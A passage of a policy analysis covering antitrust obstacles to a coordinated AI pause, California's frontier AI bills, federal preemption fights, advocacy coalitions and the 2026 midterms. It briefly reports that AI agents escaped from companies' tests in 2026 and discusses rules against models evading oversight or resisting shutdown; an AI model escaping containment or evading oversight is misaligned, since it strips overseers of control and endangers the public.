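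If there was an agreement, a court must then decide how to judge it. Courts examine most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to restrict output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

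Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where 20 million people paid $20 a month and a slowdown cut the value of their subscriptions by 5 percent for a year, they would lose $240 million and could recover $720 million. A real loss would be hard to measure because the subscribers would have to show what better model they would otherwise have received.

### Safety as a defence

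The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could argue that their case differs because the danger falls mainly on people who never bought the product, whereas a client who hires an engineer can pay for better work. No court has ruled on that argument for AI.

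The legal risk also depends on how the companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if each signs a separate contract with one auditor, and highest if they sign a pact with one another. A pact is also the most likely to hold, because commitments, verification and penalties make it credible, but those same terms would prove to a court that an agreement exists.

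Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, recommends standard setting instead. Some 600 private organisations in the United States write standards, and courts usually accept reasonable ones under the rule of reason. For example, a federal appeals court upheld standards for commercial refrigerators because they gave manufacturers objective requirements and gave states criteria for their own rules. Members of a standard-setting body may agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe. An AI standard could therefore require a model to pass certain tests before release, and this requirement would be easier to defend than a promise to develop more slowly.

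Standards bodies have abused this tolerance. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a fire safety association's vote to keep plastic conduit out of a building code. The steelmakers were bootleggers in Yandle's sense, and leading AI developers could likewise write tests that only they can afford to pass.

This suspicion has hurt the AI companies' case for a broad exemption, which they requested from Congress and regulators, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and frequent critic of technology companies, said "there is no world" in which he would agree. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

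*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, summarises the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed the more modest option of guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters telling a company whether the agency intends to challenge its plan. These would only partly reassure companies, since a letter from the Justice Department does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

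A court order requiring all five companies in the nonprofits' suit to pause would reduce the antitrust problem in much the same way, but a settlement in which they promised one another to pause would raise it again.

### What a judge can order and a regulator must decide

The suits ask judges to settle questions that legislators would normally give to a specialised agency.

| Question | A judge in one of these suits | A safety regulator |
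|---|---|---|
| Who must obey? | The defendants | Every developer above a set threshold |
| What is the evidence? | What the parties submit | Tests and incident reports that it can demand |
| What justifies a halt? | Proof that a defendant has broken the law or is about to | A dangerous capability or test result named in advance |
| When may work resume? | When the judge lifts or changes the order | When the developer meets published conditions |
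| Who checks? | The judge or an appointed monitor | Permanent technical staff and outside auditors |

According to Law360, Florida has requested an order requiring third-party guardrails, which would raise most of these questions. Somebody would have to choose the third party, decide what it tests and say what happens if a model fails. A judge could appoint an expert to do this, perhaps one of the independent evaluators that California now plans to certify, but each court might choose a different test. A regulator could apply one test to everybody and revise it as models change, but it would first need a statute authorizing it to do so, while a court can act on a complaint filed this year.

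Judges could more easily order the companies to secure their test environments, log what agents do and report every escape. Breaking into computers is already illegal, the incidents provide evidence, and a monitor could check whether a company had complied. Such an order would add duties before release, but it would not establish whether a well-contained model is safe to sell.

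## AI bills joined to other causes

Legislators can create a regulator with the power to test AI models and block their release, but few were elected to do that. Supporters and opponents of AI bills have therefore sought votes from people who care more about children, performers or electricity prices.

### California's two frontier bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the legislature passed in August covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps). Before training one, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on infrastructure.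 The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 even though the bill contained nothing about actors' likenesses or pay. More than 125 people from film and television, including Jane Fonda, Mark Ruffalo and J.J. Abrams, also supported it in an open letter. Wiener had made concessions to AI companies that August. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm.

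On September 17, Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two of Hollywood's own bills, one against vague contract terms on digital replicas and one requiring estates' consent for replicas of dead performers. He vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. The actors already had what they most wanted from him, so the veto probably did little harm to his relations with their union. There is no evidence that he connected the two decisions, though, and he had other reasons to veto the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public "a false sense of security".

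Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training | Published by large developers, who must follow it |
| Limit on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
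| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for staff who work on severe risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

Most of the provisions that survived in SB 53 concern information. A company could lawfully release a model it considers dangerous if its own published plan allows it. An early version would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed the requirement shortly before the final votes. He did not trade it for a benefit to actors or any other group. Industry opposition and the first veto better explain why the bill lost provisions.

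### The moratorium of 2025

While California was working on SB 53, Congress came close to making it unenforceable. In May 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that treated AI like other technology or made it easier to deploy. The digital rights group EFF objected that states had responded to problems with AI faster than Congress, and that the moratorium would prevent them from responding.

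IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that House Republicans exempted state laws with criminal penalties from the moratorium after consulting consumer protection groups, partly to keep laws against child sexual abuse material in force. Representative Luz Rivas tried to remove the whole moratorium but lost in the Rules Committee. The bill's taxes and spending attracted far more attention than the moratorium. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

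The Senate could pass the budget bill with a simple majority, but only if each provision affected the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore attached the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband grants. A state that wanted to enforce its AI laws would have to give up its share.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium because it threatened her state's 2024 law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, people's names, voices and likenesses, and unfair or deceptive practices. Exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

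The deal failed because of that condition. Child-safety advocates expected AI companies to call every law they disliked an undue burden. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, saying the text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

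Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. Cruz voted for it once he knew he would lose, so the count greatly exaggerates how many senators objected to preemption.

### Would the compromise have frozen frontier safety laws?

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked a law such as SB 53 in any state that took the money attached to it. SB 53 singles out AI models, so it did not count as a general law, and none of the new exemptions covered severe harm. A state could still have punished a developer for lying about its safety tests, because that is a deceptive practice, but could not have required the tests.

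California might have refused the grants, since $500 million divided equally comes to only $10 million per state. But opponents argued that the wording also put at risk each state's share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. California's share was almost $1.9 billion, a large sum to risk for a bill that Newsom had not yet signed.

No state had a frontier safety law in force that July. California enacted SB 53 in September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, both laws could have been unenforceable until mid-2030. She and her allies objected mainly on behalf of children and artists, but they also saved the frontier laws. If Cruz had dropped the words about an undue burden, he might have satisfied them and still blocked the frontier laws.

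### The defence bill, the order and the framework

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump publicly supported the idea a day after the first reports, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, led a group that wrote to the leaders of both chambers to strongly oppose any such attempt. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

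Trump then issued his December executive order, whose carve-outs for a future bill did not include frontier safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act within ten days anyway. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the administration's effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026 and had drawn opposition from some of Trump's supporters.

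In March 2026, the White House returned to Congress with a legislative framework. Kim and O'Brien (2026), in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, report that it asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, including rules on safety and discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) found that the request put the White House in conflict with both Democratic and Republican states. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) likened part of the plan to Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The same day, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

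### Two ways to pay for preemption

In June 2026, Congress had two proposals to override state AI laws for three years. In return, one would impose federal duties on frontier developers, and the other would enact laws on different subjects.

The White House negotiated the second package with key senators. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification rule, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn was leading the work on the text. She had said that the Kids Online Safety Act must come first, and the package included it, so her role was less of a reversal than it seems.

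The package resembles the worked example in which industry and child-safety groups outvote AI safety groups, because none of its three measures would require anyone to test a frontier model. Unlike in the example, free speech groups objected to the online safety bills and children's groups disliked the terms. Congress had not passed the package by early December.

The other proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, drafted these main provisions on frontier models:

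- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in one of several listed ways.
- Independent organisations with a federal licence audit those developers. They check compliance and judge whether the precautions are adequate.
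- A developer that breaks the audit rules can be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general who opt in can enforce these rules too.
- No state may enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

The published framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These requirements matter because several of the 2026 incidents began in companies' own tests.

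The audits went beyond what SB 53 requires, but they had weaknesses. An auditor would judge precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable risk. Auditors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might persuade more firms to offer audits, but it would give them less reason to be thorough.

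The draft differed from state law in smaller ways too. The Future of Privacy Forum observed that it added a $50 million revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. A well-funded company that trained a frontier model but had little revenue would therefore not count as one. The draft's whistleblower protections were also broader than SB 53's. They covered every employee and contractor, and applied to reports of illegal conduct as well as other disclosures protected under the law on federal employees, such as warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

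### Development and deployment

The draft's most important distinction was between developing a model and deploying it. States could still regulate anything that happens once a model is available for others to use. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that laws on companion chatbots would survive, but that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois might not.

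This line between development and deployment separates the causes almost as neatly as a list of exemptions would. States could still address chatbots that harm children, employers who misuse software and fraudsters who copy voices, because those harms occur after deployment. Securing a model against theft and testing it before release are part of development, which states could not regulate. A state might get around this by banning the sale of models that had not passed certain tests, much as California once stopped nuclear plants on economic grounds. Developers would probably challenge such a law as a disguised rule on development. It also would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

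Copyright owners would also lose out, because the draft would override AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. A document from Trahan's office confirmed the override.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's state rules into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI considered the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

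The House draft AI bill included provisions for other causes, such as disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI, but not everyone who might have welcomed these provisions supported the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists objections from industry, civil society and labour. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

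Both the preemption clause and the audit section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. AI companies would then want to keep the preemption clause and safety groups would want to keep the audits, so each side would have something to trade. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers but the federal audits would end.

### The power to block a model

By September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Senate negotiators were discussing stronger terms. Stan, relying on Reuters, reported that their draft would require developers to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This would bring back the strongest part of SB 1047, but officials, rather than the developer, would decide whether the risk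 was acceptable. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. If companies ran their own tests, the power to block would depend on their honesty and skill.

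Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This is the clearest example in these bills of work on one cause delaying work on another. It is possible that the AI text was not ready and child safety was a convenient excuse. Either way, the Senate lost several weeks when little time remained before the election campaign.

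According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, considered a broader AI bill impossible before the midterm elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. He thought only a much smaller measure was feasible, and planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies would control.

### Who got a carve-out

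| Proposal | Causes that it spared or rewarded | State frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws with criminal penalties, including those on child abuse material | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Children, likenesses, deceptive practices | Unenforceable for five years in states that took the money |
| December 2025 order's plan for a bill | Child safety, data centers, governments' own use of AI | Not spared |
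| White House offer, June 2026 | New federal laws on children, likenesses and age checks | Probably overridden for three years, with no replacement |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | State laws on deployed AI, including chatbots | Overridden for three years and replaced by federal duties |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not yet public | Overridden and replaced by a duty of care and a power to block |

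Children did best, with some protection in every proposal whose terms are known. Performers gained a named exemption in 2025 and the promise of a federal law in 2026. Workers and people facing algorithmic discrimination never got their own exemption. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have left many state laws protecting them in place, but only because those laws cover how employers and landlords use AI after it is deployed.

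No proposal exempted state frontier safety laws from preemption, partly because the laws' supporters had fewer votes to offer than parents' groups did. AI companies also wanted preemption largely to escape differing state rules on how they build models, so exempting those rules would have removed much of the benefit to them. Safety advocates could more realistically hope to replace state laws with federal duties, and the two most detailed attempts to do that had sponsors who worked directly on frontier risk.

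### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections changed who can offer deals on AI bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January they can block any preemption bill. Passing a safety law is harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

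Plans that emerged in the House in November would set a federal minimum and let states such as California require more. This would meet Carson's main objection but give AI companies much less of the uniformity they want. Trump has insisted on preemption since 2025 and would have little reason to sign such a law unless it contained something else he valued.

State politics may strengthen the companies' interest in a deal. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states, where many candidates had promised action on data centers and surveillance. If those states pass their own rules on frontier models, developers would benefit more from a single federal standard and might accept stricter duties to get it.

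Most people who answered an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had mattered a great deal to how they voted. The question combined two subjects, so the result is a poor guide to how many people want tests for frontier models. Democrats had not agreed on who would write a bill. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, would not rule out a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

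### A law about data center costs

The outgoing Congress passed one major bill prompted partly by public anger at AI. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure and makes data centers pay for the transmission lines they require. Its sponsors promised that families would no longer pay for those lines (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*). The Senate approved it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. Trump signed it on December 3 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

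The Act affects frontier safety only indirectly. Its sponsors presented it as a reform of permits and energy costs, and the reported disputes in Congress were about the environment, tribal consultation and public land, not model testing or state AI laws. The Act may resolve the main complaint of people who oppose data centers because of their electricity bills, and so leave a broader AI law with fewer potential allies.

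The Act could also help developers build faster. According to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), it exempts projects with limited federal involvement from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that environmental groups used against nuclear reactors in the Calvert Cliffs case. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court. These changes will make it harder for campaigners to slow AI through environmental lawsuits, at least where a project needs federal permission.

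Oregon's two Democratic senators delayed the final Senate vote on the permitting bill while they pushed for amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, joined industry groups in supporting the bill, while several large environmental organisations and the civil rights group NAACP opposed it. The bill offered unions jobs but weakened environmentalists' legal powers, so the two groups took opposite sides even though both may dislike AI companies.

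### Britain adds copyright to its AI bill

American negotiators mostly offered other causes in exchange for weaker AI rules. In Britain, another cause became part of the safety bill itself.

Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers first planned a short bill that would have required those companies to submit models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. The bill had a narrow purpose and few obvious opponents apart from the companies.

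Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, tried to amend an unrelated government bill on the use of data so that it would require AI developers to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney supported her. The Lords backed a version of her amendment by 272 votes to 125 on May 12, 2025, and the elected House of Commons removed it two days later by 297 to 168. The Lords passed new versions three more times, by 287 to 118, 242 to 116 and 221 to 116, before giving way in June.

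Kidron used the Data (Use and Access) Bill to get the government's attention, since the bill could not become law until both chambers agreed on it. The government argued that copyright and AI needed a separate law. The final act required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, but imposed no disclosure duty on developers.

That same June, the Guardian reported that ministers had put off the short safety bill in favour of a comprehensive one that would also deal with copyright and would not be ready before the next session of Parliament. Copyright was only one cause of the delay. Ministers had also been reluctant to move ahead of the Trump administration. But adding copyright meant a plan to test a few companies' models had to wait for an agreement between the technology and creative industries, which had been fighting for years.

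The EU had shown that a law combining AI and copyright can pass by including copyright duties in its AI Act. This was easier for the EU than for British ministers, who still had to choose their copyright rules. The EU had decided in 2019 when companies could copy works for data mining and how owners could opt out, so the AI Act only had to make developers respect those rules.

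## Cross-party coalitions and the dispute over joining them

The alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium only had to agree to oppose it. In 2026, several organisations tried to build similar alliances in support of binding rules for AI companies.

### The New Orleans declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, made the broadest attempt. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that participants wrote a statement of principles over several workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. The meeting took place in late January 2026, and FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on March 4. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the organisers invited unions, religious groups and civil society organisations and deliberately left out industry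 leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists more than 40 organisations that signed. They include the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, also endorsed it. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio did too.

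Three of the organisations, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, later sued together to stop the development of new frontier models. The declaration may have helped bring them together, although advocacy groups often cooperate without one.

FLI reported that 83 percent of Americans polled agreed with the most popular principle, "Humanity must remain in control of AI". That is weak evidence of support for a law, since the statement includes no tradeoff and hardly anyone would argue the opposite. FLI also planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

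### What the principles would require

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, and signers agree only "with the spirit" of them. Five are clearly policies relevant to safety.

| Kind of principle | Number | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-relevant policy | 5 | A conditional ban on superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown; outside review of highly autonomous systems before development; independent safety standards |
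| Safety-relevant if a law applied them to severe harm | 4 | Honest claims about capabilities; liability for inadequate safety controls; criminal penalties for executives; explanations of failures |
| General aims with no specific duty | 3 | Human control, and keeping humanity's future options open |
| Children, relationships and chatbots | 7 | Mental health tests, labels on AI-made content, limits on addictive design |
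| Rights and personhood | 6 | Privacy, free speech, no legal personhood for AI |
| Economic and political power | 5 | Monopolies, bailouts, sharing the gains from AI |
| Other duties of companies | 3 | Professional duties, no undue influence over regulators |

The five safety principles go further than SB 53, which lets a developer release any model its own plan allows. But no principle requires companies to protect models from theft or to report incidents to the government. The only one that expressly requires testing before release covers chatbots' effects on mental health and "other known harms".

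### Where the signers disagree

The declaration leaves several of its most important terms undefined. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in", but it does not define superintelligence or say who would measure the consensus and how much would be enough. Outside review would apply to highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", so a company could avoid it by arguing that its system is obviously controllable. Anyone drafting a bill would have to settle these points, and if Critch's idea of a conflationary alliance is right, some signers would then leave.

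Supporters already explain the declaration in very different ways. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The progressive campaign group Ekō, in the petition on its page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), attacks billionaires who risk everything to get richer. A conservative who signs to protect the family and a progressive who signs to restrain the rich could both support a ban on superintelligence, but they would probably disagree about who should own and profit from the AI that is still allowed.

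On September 15, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders shared a stage in Washington at FLI's "Pro-Human Assembly". Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to domestic regulation. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, called the two men's proposals "far apart".

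A chip embargo could conceivably serve as leverage for a treaty, but Bannon proposed it as a quarantine, which would allow little of the cooperation needed to verify a pause. Both men could support the declaration because none of its principles mentions other countries. The principles also omit data centers, which divide the unions, and the copyright dispute. These omissions made a broad coalition possible, but they also mean the declaration can't show what its members would accept in a bill.

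### Three organisations compared

Other organisers built smaller coalitions with money or local campaigns behind them.

| | Alliance for a Better Future | Humans First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Conservative and family groups | Organisers from the Trump movement and the left | Democratic operatives, tech workers, unions and parents |
| Money | At least $10 million planned for 2026 | Began with help from the Center for AI Safety | About $5 million at launch, with a goal of $15 million |
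| Demands | Guardrails on AI development; no federal removal of state protections | No political money from "Big AI"; a Florida bill on children's chatbots | Candidates' commitment to safety regulation |
| Methods | Lobbying and advertising | Town halls and a pledge | Election spending |

The Alliance for a Better Future began soon after the White House published its framework in March. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* lists the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among its members. The group called itself "pro-innovation" but accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty".

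In *The AI Factions*, a guide published by the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) instead classifies the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI ally of the industry's campaign network. Gage reports that the Alliance spent nearly $2 million supporting three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. Helping Republicans makes the group's independence from the industry harder to judge, but it does not show that the group had changed its view of AI.

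Humans First has a wider political range. Spitfire News, which attended a New York town hall in March, found that the group's organisers included Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent, and Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The three organisers who spoke that evening all had left-wing backgrounds. They asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their largest investors. The Florida bill they supported would require children to have a parent's permission for a companion chatbot account. It would help with children's safety but would not restrict frontier models.

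The Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Its donors include employees of AI companies and the American Federation of Teachers. In October its sister organisation warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

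### A statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI. Six days later, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

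The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A safety researcher can sign because the race is dangerous, and would want Anthropic to stop racing. An accelerationist can sign because the warnings seem hypocritical, and might be satisfied if Anthropic stopped making them. Since the signers agreed on a judgement of one company, their signatures are poor evidence that they support any particular rule.

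### What the midterms could show

Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by Gage's count. Of this, $27.9 million came from the industry's Leading the Future network, which opposes strict regulation. The rest came from groups that favour regulation, including Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

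All five of the Guardrails Alliance's targets in the general election lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, a similar group. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, was on both lists, so the groups opposed ten different candidates. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had a 90 percent chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 percent of the time. A national swing affects many races at once, which makes nine losses even more likely.

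Public First supported candidates of both parties, so its results are more informative. The four Democrats Gage names won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The network wanted much the same AI policy from both, so party seems to have mattered more than its spending. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails opposed, is harder to attribute to the national swing, but it is only one race.

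Safety groups also suffered a notable defeat before the general election. In June, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat after Public First and Leading the Future spent heavily on opposite sides of the race.

In the clearest result, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centers with shaping key races. These results show that opposition to data centers wins votes, but none of the measures concerned testing frontier models. To measure the groups' own influence, researchers would need to compare the candidates the groups targeted with similar candidates whom nobody targeted.

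### The case against a mass movement

In about September 2025, before any of these coalitions existed, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued against building a popular movement for AI safety. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, made four main predictions:

1. The movement would get stuck on outdated demands. Useful AI policies change as the technology does, but people who join a movement for one demand may see a change as betrayal. Campaigners for road safety could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.
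2. Stronger causes would capture it. To recruit enough people, organisers would have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big companies, and those worries would gradually set the agenda.
3. Its funding would discredit real public support. Legislators treat protest as a sign of what many other voters think, and would stop doing so if they learned that wealthy donors had organised it.
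4. Its worst moments would damage the reputation of AI safety experts.

Leicht preferred separate, narrow organisations that represent particular groups, such as workers or artists concerned about copyright. His example was Encode, a youth group that had worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. If one organisation made a mistake, the others would not share the blame.

FLI's declaration partly avoided the problem of outdated demands by naming no technical thresholds. Its principle against systems that resist shutdown was still relevant after AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. But Leicht had also warned that vague demands let politicians satisfy a movement with ineffective laws, and the declaration is open to that criticism.

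Opposition to data centers attracted far more votes than frontier safety did, but residents opposed them for their own reasons, so their success doesn't show that they captured a safety movement. The reaction to the Obernolte–Trahan draft is better evidence of capture. In July 2026, Leicht described in *The Flood* how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan over preemption. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The advertisements did not discuss the audits and other safety duties the draft would have created.

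Leicht blamed the broad alliance that had defeated the moratorium, because most of its members would never accept preemption in return for frontier safety rules. The safety groups had also bet on a better offer. They had some reason to, since the Senate's September draft included a power to block unsafe models. But that offer followed the summer's incidents, which the groups could not have counted on, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

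The episode is also a problem for Leicht's first essay, because the child-safety groups and unions he now named among the opponents of a deal are the kind of narrow organisation he had recommended. Keeping such groups separate may protect their reputations, but it doesn't make them care more about frontier models. His later essay asks donors to fund many safety organisations with different politics, which would give legislators of each party a safety group they could work with.

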